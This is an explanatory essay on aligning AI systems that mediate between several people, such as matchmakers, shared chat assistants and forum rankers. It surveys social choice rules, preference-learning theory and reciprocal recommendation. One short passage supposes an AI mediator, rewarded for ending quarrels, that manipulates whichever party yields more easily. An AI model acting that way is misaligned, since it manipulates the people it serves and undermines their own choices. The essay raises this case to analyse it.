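# Aligning AI systems that mediate between many users

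## What changes when an AI serves several people at once

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to. Much of this research is about whether one system does what one person meant by their instructions. But a growing number of AI systems are *mediating systems*, meaning that their actions shape how two or more people meet, talk or see each other.

A matchmaker is the simplest case, since each match is a single choice that concerns two people. On the dating app Known, a new member talks to an AI voice for about 15 minutes about upbringing, past relationships and what they are looking for. According to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026), one member got a match weeks later, with a written summary of why the two might suit each other, and could pay US$15 to meet.

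The second case is an assistant in a work chat. Anthropic sells a version of its AI model Claude that joins channels in Slack, a workplace chat program. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude per channel that deals with everyone there, so anyone can hand it a task or pick up where a colleague left off. It remembers what happens in the channel, and *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) adds that it can follow a conversation and decide when to join in. Suppose Ana asks it to ship a software release on Friday, and Ben asks the same assistant to hold that release back.

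In the third case, nobody gives the system instructions. A neighbourhood forum with several thousand members uses a ranking system to decide which posts each member sees first. Each decision determines what a reader looks at, how large an audience the writer gets, and whose posts go unread.

More products of the first two kinds appeared during 2026. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reports that Grindr has launched Edge, a premium tier that evaluates the compatibility of two profiles and recommends dates. Anthropic said in June that its internal version of Claude Tag was creating 65% of its product team's code. In August, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) described how Slack was bringing coding agents from several companies into shared channels, where a whole team can watch and steer work that one programmer and one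 agent had mostly done alone. *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (Holt, 2026) reported a similar shared workspace from OpenAI. ChatGPT also has group chats for up to 20 people, and FutureCIO's *OpenAI rolls out group chats in ChatGPT* lists settling debates among the things the model can do in them.

### Acting for someone and acting between people

A *principal* is a person whose goals, instructions or interests the system is supposed to serve. The *alignment target* is what the system is meant to pursue or respect, which may be one user's wishes, a combination of many users' wishes, or a rule for deciding between them. With a single principal, the target is more or less whatever that person wants, but with several, a designer who has identified all the principals must still specify the target.

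An assistant can affect many people and still have only one principal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from third parties, whose interests Claude should still weigh. If Claude translates for a traveller, the traveller is a principal and the hotel clerk is not. If it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing their interests. In both cases Claude acts for one person, much as a lawyer does. An assistant that mediates between users has a role closer to a divorce mediator's. Both parties are its principals, so it cannot resolve a conflict between them by taking its principal's side.

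It isn't always clear whether a product acts for one person or serves several. Grindr's chief executive, George Arison, told Marketplace that Edge is almost like a concierge for the person using it, which suggests that it acts for that person. But the people it recommends are also on the platform, and many of them presumably joined to find a date too. The designer decides whether to treat them as principals or third parties, and that decision changes whom the system should recommend.

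### Where the single-user assumption comes from

The *single-user assumption* is the design premise that one person's instructions and satisfaction define good behaviour. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace it to the conversation format and training objective developers use for large language models, the text-trained systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

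An application uses a chat template to pass a conversation to the model. The template labels each message by its source, usually "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the human and "assistant" for the model. When Ana and Ben both write in a channel, the application puts their words under the single "user" label, with each name in front as ordinary text. A template could give each person a separate label, but none of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested did so.

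The labels matter because authority depends on them. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by source: OpenAI's own rules override a developer's, and a developer's override a user's. If two instructions have equal rank, the later one takes precedence. This makes sense for one person, because someone who asks for a long summary and then a short one has changed their mind. But Ana and Ben have equal rank, so the rule, read literally, lets whoever typed last decide about the release.

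Training pushes in the same direction. In the first stage the model learns from example conversations, each paired with one good reply, and so learns to look for a single best answer to whatever is in front of it. In the next stage people compare pairs of replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score $r$ that predicts those comparisons, and the assistant then learns to write replies that score well. The standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

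$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. If 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether 70 people firmly want A and 30 just as firmly want B, or all 100 are nearly indifferent and would each pick A seven times in ten, so the scores don't distinguish a divided group from a lukewarm one. As Yang and colleagues put it, the reward comes to represent what an average or aggregated user likes, and the record of who wanted what is lost.

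This argument rests on how the models are built, since Yang and colleagues did not train a model with separate user roles to see whether it would do better. They did vary how the names appeared in the text, but this made little difference to how well models guarded restricted information, so clearer labels alone probably won't help much. For now, companies handle part of the problem outside the model. In Claude Tag, administrators choose which tools and data Claude can reach in which channels, and a Claude set up for the sales team does not share its memories with one set up for engineers.

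### What is different about the mediated case

Yang and colleagues describe the change in terms of *utility*, a number standing for how good an outcome is for one person. With one principal, every possible action $a$ has one utility $u(a)$, and the assistant should choose the action with the highest. With $N$ principals every action has $N$ utilities, and "the highest" means nothing until somebody supplies a rule for comparing them. Their own formulation is to maximize a weighted sum,

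$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a)$$

within limits set by who outranks whom and who may see what. Here $U_i$ is the utility of user $i$ and $w_i$ the weight that user gets. The weights come from outside the formula.

When an AI serves several people at once, they share the outcome, so each action has a utility for every one of them. If six friends ask an assistant to book dinner together, it books one table, and the vegetarian and the steak lover eat at the same restaurant. If they had asked separately, it could have recommended a different restaurant to suit each person.

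An *externality* is an effect of serving one person that falls on someone else. If a team member gets the shared assistant to move the weekly meeting to four o'clock because that suits her, a colleague who collects a child from school at four now has a conflict. Assistants with a single user cause externalities too. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built for one person that had come to involve other people, in settings such as family conversations and planning among friends. The effects it describes include one person's stored data becoming visible to others who share the assistant, and sensitive inferences about people who never used it. A designer can treat these side effects as limits on an otherwise good service in an ordinary assistant, but not in a matchmaker, where every introduction affects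 a second person.

The mediator may also know things about each party that the others do not. In the sale of a used car, for example, the seller might privately tell the assistant that she would accept £4,000, and the buyer might privately tell it that he would go up to £5,000. Only the assistant then knows that a sale is possible. It can use this knowledge to help them agree, but its proposals can reveal what it was told even if it never repeats it. If it proposes £4,900, the seller learns that the buyer has more to spend than he let on. Yang and colleagues model this by giving each user a private context, parts of which the assistant may see. The assistant then has to decide what it may use, what it may disclose, and to whom.

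What people want can itself change through the mediation. Two flatmates quarrel over a radio in the kitchen at eight in the morning. The assistant explains, with permission, that one of them works nights, and the other no longer wants the radio on. People often go to a mediator in the hope of exactly this. It does spoil the obvious test of success, which is to ask whether everyone got what they wanted, because a system can pass that test by talking people into wanting what it has arranged. Known's written case for each match is a mild example of such persuasion. (It did not work on Marie Lansley, the member whom the South China Morning Post followed. She decided that the stranger was not her type.)

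When an AI serves one user, a rule against manipulating that user addresses much of the risk, and Anthropic gives Claude such a rule. Manipulation is harder to prevent when the AI mediates a quarrel between two flatmates, because making one more willing to compromise usually helps the other. A system that is rewarded whenever a quarrel ends will do best by pressuring whichever flatmate gives in more easily.

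### Failing to coordinate and wanting different things

The difficulty of serving several people at once depends on whether their wishes are really incompatible, and often they aren't. If Ana is free on Tuesday and Thursday, Ben is free on Thursday and Friday, and neither has seen the other's calendar, they may fail to meet even though both want to. This is a *coordination failure*, because some available outcome would make everyone better off than they are now. In a *real conflict*, any available change that makes one person better off makes someone else worse off.

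Yang and colleagues tested models on both. In one scenario, the assistant has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. In another, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model, while an engineer asks to carry on and to post updates on a personal blog. Arranging the meeting takes information and patience, and an assistant that served any one participant well would choose the same time slot as one that served them all. Even so, the best of the 26 models in the study arranged a valid meeting in only about four cases out of five. In the dispute over the halt, learning more about the chief executive or the engineer would not reveal an action that satisfies both. The test has a correct answer only because its designers ruled that company priorities and higher rank prevail.

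The car sale has something of each. Any price between £4,000 and £5,000 leaves both people better off than no sale, so a mediator that fails to arrange the sale wastes £1,000 of shared gain. At a price $p$, the seller gains $p - 4000$ and the buyer gains $5000 - p$. If pounds measure utility, the two gains add up to 1,000 at every price in the range. A mediator told to maximize the total would arrange the sale but have no reason to prefer one price to another, although the price is what the two people would argue about. If the mediator gave the seller even slightly more weight than the buyer, the best price would be £5,000, and the seller would get the whole gain.

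People disagree about how much of life is coordination and how much is conflict. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that alignment researchers tend to picture either a single user or all of humanity and skip the groups in between. His example was a household robot serving a family of two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. One reader answered that some improvements would please almost everyone, such as saving people dying of cancer, and that an AI should do the good things that are possible and leave the impossible ones alone. Miller replied that agreement quickly disappears once an issue becomes political, and he doubted that even research into longer lives would please everybody.

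A mediator should start with the gains its users share, since one that misses them is a bad mediator on almost any view of its job. But this advice is little help in the cases that matter here. The robot still has to choose one bedtime for the toddler when the parents disagree, the forum has only one top slot on each screen, and, as the car example shows, two people can quarrel over a gain they both want. What should a mediator aim at when its principals want different things, and do systems built with that aim help real users?

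## Combining conflicting preferences into one target

A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for an outcome. A designer who wants a single target for several people needs such a rule, and the main candidates rank outcomes differently even in small cases. Suppose three friends, A, B and C, ask a shared assistant to choose a plan for Saturday, and the assistant somehow has an accurate score from 0 to 10 for how much each plan is worth to each friend.

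| Plan | A | B | C | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 90 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 224 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

A and B rank the plans X, Y, Z from best to worst, and C ranks them in reverse, so switching from any plan to another makes someone worse off. X wins a majority vote and has the highest total score. Y has the highest product of scores, and Z has the highest minimum score.

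### The main rules and the case for each

Yang and colleagues wrote down the weighted sum, or utilitarian rule, $W = \sum_i w_i u_i$, for an assistant with many users. With equal weights, X beats Y by 20 to 19. If X is chosen over Y, A and B gain two points each and C loses three, which is a net gain because a point counts the same whoever gets it.

The economist John Harsanyi argued for this rule in "Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility" (1955). He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory, so that a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. He also assumed that the group's preferences follow the same theory, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. From these assumptions, he proved that the group's score must be a weighted sum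 of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

A coin flip between X and Z shows how the product fails this test. The flip gives the three friends expected utilities of 7.5, 7 and 3. These add up to 17.5, halfway between the sums for X and Z, as expected utility theory requires. Their product is 157.5, higher than the product for either X or Z. An assistant that maximized the product of expected utilities would therefore rather flip the coin than carry out either plan.

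The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it can be reasonable to prefer a coin toss. If two people need the same indivisible thing, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than simply giving it to one of them. But if a weighted sum of their utilities gives the same score to either person getting it, the sum must give the toss that score too. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has to reject the assumption that a group's preferences follow expected utility theory. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so it supports adding up people's utilities without showing that everyone's count equally.

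The worst-off-first rule, $W = \min_i u_i$, selects Z. People often trace it to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), although Rawls applied the idea to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income and liberties. The case for it is that C has the most serious complaint under X, and nobody has a complaint that serious under Z. The drawback is that, compared with Y, Z gives C one more point but gives A three fewer and B two fewer. The rule would still select Z if a thousand people were in A's position.

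The Nash product comes from John Nash's "The Bargaining Problem" (1950):

$$W = \prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is what person $i$ gets if there is no agreement, which the table takes to be zero. Nash proposed that a reasonable settlement between two bargainers should leave no gain unclaimed and treat people in identical positions identically. It should also not change when somebody rescales their own utilities, or when an option nobody chose disappears. Only the product meets all of these conditions. It rewards proportional gains, so Y scores higher than X because it quadruples what C gets while reducing what A gets by 20% and what B gets by 22%. The result also depends on the fallbacks. If C could get 3.5 without an agreement while A and B would get nothing, C's gain from Y would shrink to 0.5, and Z would have the higher product, 37.5 to 28. This rule favors people with good alternatives,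 which is realistic as an account of bargaining but less obviously fair.

A designer can also maximize the sum subject to a floor. With a floor of 3 per person, X drops out because C would get only 1, and Y beats Z by 19 to 15. The choice depends heavily on where the floor is set. At 4.5 the designer would choose Z, and at 6 no plan qualifies, so the assistant would have to look for a fourth (generative social choice is based on having a language model write new options). One natural floor is what each person would get without the system. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, use "uplift" to mean that everyone ends up above that level. They studied algorithms that shortlist items for people with different tastes, and showed that a shortlist with no randomness can always achieve the highest total welfare, but that in some cases only a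 randomized one achieves uplift.

Several of these rules belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks options the same way as the Nash product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility. For the three friends, Y scores highest for every $p$ between about −4.35 and 0.78, so a designer who wants to favour the worst-off but isn't sure how much can reasonably choose Y. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes an algorithm that builds on this idea. It produces a small set of policies such that, for every $p$ in the family, at least one is close to the best. People can then compare the policies' consequences before they choose a definition of welfare.

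### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The example simply gave the assistant each user's utilities. In expected utility theory, a person's utilities come from their choices among gambles, and those choices leave the zero and the unit arbitrary, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. C would make the same choices if C's numbers were 10, 40 and 50 instead of 1, 4 and 5. But the sums would become 29, 55 and 60, so the sum would pick Z. The lowest utilities would become 9, 7 and 5, so worst-off first would pick X. Changing C's unit therefore makes these two rules swap answers. The product would still pick Y, because every plan's product would go up tenfold.

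The rules therefore need different information. To use the sum, the assistant must know whether C's loss is bigger than A's gain. To put the worst-off person first, it must know who is worse off. The product requires only a fallback for each person, and a majority vote requires no comparison between people.

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that such comparisons have no scientific basis. Harsanyi replied that people make them all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. A common shortcut is to give everyone the same scale, from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. On that scale A's utilities are 1, 0.6 and 0, B's are 1, 0.5 and 0, and C's are 0, 0.75 and 1. X still has the highest sum, 2 to Y's 1.85, but worst-off first now favors Y. The shortcut also gives the same weight to a person who barely cares about Saturday as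 to one whose month depends on it.

An assistant that talks to people can learn how strongly they hold a preference by asking what they would give up to get their way. The time a person takes to compare options can also carry information about how strongly they feel, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). These measures are rough, but they are enough to tell a mild preference from a serious need, which is often the distinction a mediator has to make.

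### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A cautious designer might ignore how strongly people hold their preferences and use only each person's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four conditions at once. The rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. And there must be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always adopts.

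Majority voting can leave a group without a best plan even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose A ranks three plans in the order X, Y, Z, B ranks them Y, Z, X, and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each plan therefore loses to another by majority vote, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*.

One solution is to stop requiring a method that works for every possible set of rankings. Flatmates arguing about a thermostat, for example, probably each have a favourite temperature and like others less the further they are from it. With preferences like that, the median person's favourite wins a majority vote against any other setting.

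Another option is to give up independence. The *Borda count* awards points by position, so with three plans, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0. On the friends' original rankings, X gets 4, Y gets 3 and Z gets 2. Now add two slightly worse copies of Y, such as the same dinner half an hour and an hour later, which all three friends rank just below Y. X then has 8 points and Y has 9, so Y wins, although none of the friends has changed how they rank X against Y.

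The best way for a mediator to avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem is to use more than rankings. If an assistant has utilities that it can compare between people, it can maximize their sum or give priority to the worst-off, and either rule works for any set of preferences without producing cycles or a dictator. Arrow's theorem shows how little can be done with rankings alone, so anyone who thinks that A's and C's stakes are comparable has a way around it.

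Amartya Sen found a different conflict in "The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal" (1970). He proved that no rule can handle every set of preferences, follow unanimous ones, and give at least two people some private choice of their own. In his example, two men have a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the other man read it. The second would most like the prude to have to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man decides about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the second man reads it, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

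Sen suggested giving unanimity less weight when it rests on preferences about what other people do. Others have answered that the two men could trade their rights by signing a contract under which the prude reads the book, though someone would have to enforce it. Forum members also have preferences about what other members read. A ranking system that adds up every preference counts these too, so its designer has to decide whether it should.

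People may also misreport what they want. A procedure is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by doing so. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if a rule always picks one winner from people's rankings, and any of three or more options can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't solve the problem. If the assistant adds up the utilities the friends report, C can claim that Y is worth 10 instead of 4. This raises Y's total to 25, and C gets Y, which C prefers to X. A can respond by reporting 0 for Y, which lowers its total to 17, but the reports then contain little information about what anyone wants.

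With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. If the assistant sets the thermostat to the median of the reported temperatures, a person who lies can only move it away from their own favourite. Matchmaking also restricts preferences, since people care mostly about their own partner, and designers there often aim for a stable matching instead of a high sum. The assistant can also draw one friend at random and follow that friend's wishes. Nobody then gains by lying, but C's strong objection to X counts for no more than a mild one would.

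### What ordinary preference training does with disagreement

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons are already using a rule for combining preferences, usually without having chosen one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks replies by Borda count, which they define as a reply's average chance of winning:

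$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible replies and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score. Then the best-fitting scores reproduce each reply's average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as the Borda counts. If the three friends were the raters and the Saturday plans were the replies, X would win two thirds of its comparisons, Y half and Z a third. The trained model would favour X, and the strength of C's feelings would not affect the scores.

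Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. When trained on customers' comparisons of its answers, the bot learns to mention the grants less. The majority slightly prefers this, but it could keep a poorer student from going to college. Mentioning the grants has higher average utility. No method can reliably recover average utility from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

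The Borda count can suit a mediator because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, it tends to favour replies many people find acceptable over replies that a narrower majority loves. Critics say that this rewards blandness. Near-copies are a bigger worry than in ordinary elections, because a language model asked the same question many times will produce many paraphrases of one answer, and the number of paraphrases can affect which answer wins. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to replies with many near neighbours, but somebody still has to define how similar two replies must be to count as neighbours.

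A developer can at least find out where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. They tested them on data in which one set of comparisons rewarded helpful replies and another rewarded harmless ones, with no labels showing which set a comparison came from. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time. The rate was 13% for one version of their model when they scored each reply by the low end of its range, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would protect a minority of users with different values.

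Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing one reply's score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that the standard training method and a broad class of related methods can then fail two basic tests. They can rank one reply above another when every rater prefers the other. They can also miss a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when the model could represent that ranking. These failures happen because the methods maximize overall fit, and a unanimous comparison may have little effect on that fit if its replies differ only in features that matter little elsewhere.

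Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that passes both tests. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries replies in order of how many majority contests they win and takes the first one that the model can place there without overriding a unanimous preference. The rule needs complete rankings from every rater and assumes that the model could represent each of them. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) pointed out a wrong value in the original impossibility proof, but the result still holds once it is corrected. They then dropped the assumption that the model could represent every rater's ranking, and looked for the reward model that comes closest to respecting unanimous and majority preferences. On real comparisons from a deliberation dataset, their method produced 16% fewer violations than standard training.

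Even if a model passes these tests, its users may be much less satisfied on average than they could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ stand for how closely people's choices follow their utilities. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

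$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 5$, a user who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose 1% of users value one reply at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 99% value that reply at 0 and each of the others at about 0.004. The first reply has an average utility of 0.01 and the others have about 0.004, but in any pair of replies each is chosen half the time, so the comparison data can't be used to tell them apart.

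The Borda count guarantees only the square of this bound, or about 6.4 at $\beta = 5$. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, and with this restriction the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound with or without this restriction. It trains a model whose replies are preferred at least half the time, on average, over those of any rival model. The method is named after Nash's game theory and is unrelated to the Nash product. For the three friends, it would choose X, which beats both other plans by two to one. Low distortion guarantees a decent average, but that does not solve C's problem.

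Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases to show what preference data can leave out. Collecting slightly more data from each person could recover much of it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of people there are and what each type wants. A designer could then maximize any welfare function, including one that protects C.

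### Learning from what several people do

A shared assistant could also learn its users' preferences by watching them. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to maximize a person's payoff but has to infer that payoff from how the person behaves. Fickinger, Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Russell (2020) extended this to several people in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Each person has a private payoff function, and the robot tries to maximize the sum.

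Fickinger and colleagues' main case is an apprenticeship. People first demonstrate what they like by choosing among several options, and then the robot chooses for everyone. Since the robot learns from people's choices, a person can mislead it by choosing something other than their favourite. But that person then has to live with the worse option during the demonstration. The researchers studied how far this keeps people honest.

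In the Saturday plans example, suppose each friend first picks their own plan for ten weekends, and the assistant then picks a shared plan. If everyone acts honestly and the assistant works out their utilities, it chooses X and C gets 1 point a week. C could instead keep choosing Y over Z to convince the assistant that Y is worth 6 to C, so that Y totals 21 and beats X. C would lose one point a week for the first ten weeks and gain three points a week afterwards. C therefore does better by being honest if the shared plan lasts three weekends, losing ten points to gain nine, but does better by lying if it lasts a year. The points people lose by lying do little to deter them when the assistant watches briefly and then acts for a long time. Fickinger and colleagues also proposed giving people shared control of the system, so that it learns what they want while it serves them.

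### Choosing the consequences first

With most of these methods, researchers choose a training procedure and then examine its effects on people. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead start from the effects a system could have on each person and look for the model that produces the effects they want.

An assistant that picks restaurants for a group might describe each one by how quiet and how cheap it is. Suppose one restaurant is 2 points quieter than another and 1 point less cheap, so the difference between them is the vector $\alpha = (2, -1)$. Dana gives both features a weight of 1, so Dana's preference vector is $\theta = (1, 1)$. Eli cares only about price and has the vector $(0, 3)$. The inner product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Taking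 the inner product of $\alpha$ with each person's vector shows that the quieter restaurant is worth $2 - 1 = 1$ point more to Dana and 3 points less to Eli.

The *impact vector* of a system summarizes what it delivers over all the choices it will face:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a choice between two options, $\alpha_z$ is the difference between them, and $p_z$ is the chance that the system takes the first. Subtracting a half means that the comparison is with flipping a coin. If the assistant always picks the quiet restaurant, its impact is $(1, -0.5)$, so the group gets one more point of quiet and half a point less of cheapness than coin flips would give them. A person's welfare is the inner product of their preferences with the impact:

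$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

Dana gains 0.5 and Eli loses 1.5.

This is useful because people's welfare depends on a model's internal settings in a complicated way, but depends linearly on the model's impact. The achievable impacts form a solid shape with flat sides, and maximizing the weighted sum means going as far as possible in the direction of the group's average preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that each impact inside the shape corresponds to one setting of the model, ignoring changes that would not affect any of its choices. A designer can therefore pick an impact inside the shape and work back to the model that produces it.

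The designer can easily limit harm by requiring that person $n$'s welfare not fall below a floor $b_n$. This removes part of the shape, and the designer looks for the best point in what is left. With one restaurant choice and a floor of zero for both people, only the coin flip meets both floors, since whatever helps Dana hurts Eli. With many choices the assistant can do better by picking cheap places when the price gap is large and quiet ones when it is small. The solution maximizes an ordinary weighted sum, with extra weight on the people whose welfare would otherwise fall below their floors. Raising a common floor as high as possible gives the worst-off-first rule, so several of the rules for the three friends are special cases of one problem.

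Wojtowicz and colleagues also found a family of strategyproof rules. If each choice is settled by a vote that counts only which side a person is on, people gain nothing by exaggerating, so voting honestly is best on each choice and therefore overall. One such rule draws a participant at random for each choice, and a single model can match its average effects exactly or as closely as desired. This lottery has the same weakness seen in the case of C's strong objection. When a few people care a great deal and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, it can lose almost all the achievable welfare.

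Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary preference training comes close to this lottery. If the system will face the same mix of choices it was trained on, it has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each choice and copying their answer. Raters who always choose their favourite then have no reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that raters can gain by misreporting under the Borda count, but they make a different assumption about how the system uses the trained reward model. They assume that it searches for the reply with the highest score, which gives raters a reason to push down their favourite's closest rival. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it picks each option about as often as raters did.

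To see how much these choices matter, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from four sets of real decisions, in which people chose between patients for a kidney, recipients for donated food, groups of characters in trolley problems, and replies from a language model. For each set, they computed how much welfare would be lost by drawing a participant at random instead of maximizing the sum. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice, so 1 means that everyone agrees.

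| Decisions | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model replies | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss grows as agreement falls. Wojtowicz and colleagues call it limited, which is true compared with the worst case, but two fifths of the possible welfare is a lot to give up for honesty. In the data on language model replies, which came from 2,387 people, the weighted sum, ordinary training and the random draw all left some people worse off than coin flips would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to meet, so protecting them considerably reduced welfare for everyone else.

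All of these welfare figures come from fitted preferences, and no system acted on them. The model fit the kidney decisions well, predicting about 88% of a person's unseen choices. For the trolley problems it predicted 60%, not much better than guessing, so the 41.8% in particular may reflect poor estimates as much as real disagreement. Letting preferences depend more flexibly on the features changed the welfare results only slightly.

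### Whether preferences are the right input

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2024) question the starting point of all this work. They argue that a preference records what someone would choose but not why. C might give X a 1 because it sounds dull, or because it's a comedy night that makes fun of C's religion. Most people would think the second reason should count for more, but the number is the same. It may also be impossible to put some values on one scale. And expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent, so it doesn't rule out cruel ones.

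"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. On this view, an AI mediator should meet the standards for a good mediator, and users' preferences are only part of what it considers. This explains some judgements that are hard to explain with a welfare function. For example, it would give a forum's designer a reason to ignore a prude's wishes about what other people read, without having to decide how much weight to give them.

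But people disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues argue that choosing the principles for an AI model's written "constitution" is itself a way of combining preferences, and that someone still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. If A thinks a mediator should respect the majority and C thinks it should protect whoever stands to lose most, their disagreement has the same form as the one about Saturday, and whoever has the authority to settle it still needs a rule.

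The reply shows that a group can't avoid combining its members' views, but it doesn't answer the criticism of preferences. A standard can rule out some plans and some reasons before the assistant combines anyone's preferences, and people who disagree about Saturday may well agree on the standard. The three friends could decide in advance that the assistant should never pick a plan that humiliates one of them. They would still need the sum, the product or a floor to choose among the remaining plans.

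## Choosing whom to introduce

A matchmaker makes a separate choice for each user, rather than one choice for the whole group, as a shared assistant does when it plans a Saturday. The matchmaker's choices still affect one another, because the people it recommends have their own preferences and limited time. Researchers call this problem *reciprocal recommendation*. Unlike a film recommendation, which only has to please the viewer, an introduction succeeds only if both people want it.

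### How a system scores a pair

Most systems start from two estimates: the chance $p_{ij}$ that user $i$ would like user $j$, and the chance $q_{ji}$ that $j$ would like $i$ back. The product $p_{ij}\,q_{ji}$ is the chance of a match if the system shows them to each other. Suppose Tom would like Una with probability 0.8, but she would like him with probability only 0.1, so their chance of a match is 0.08. If Tom and Vera would each like the other with probability 0.4, their chance is 0.16. The system therefore ranks Vera above Una on Tom's list, even though he is less likely to like her.

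Some platforms multiply more factors than these. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, describe the score that CoupLink, a Japanese dating service, computes for each man and woman:

$$\delta_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,\lambda_j\,\beta_{ij}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the chances that he and she log in, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the chance that he likes her profile, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the chance that she returns the like. CoupLink predicts all four from profiles and past behaviour. When its model compares a like that a woman returned with one that she didn't, it gives the returned like the higher probability 80% of the time. The figure for men's first likes is 91%.

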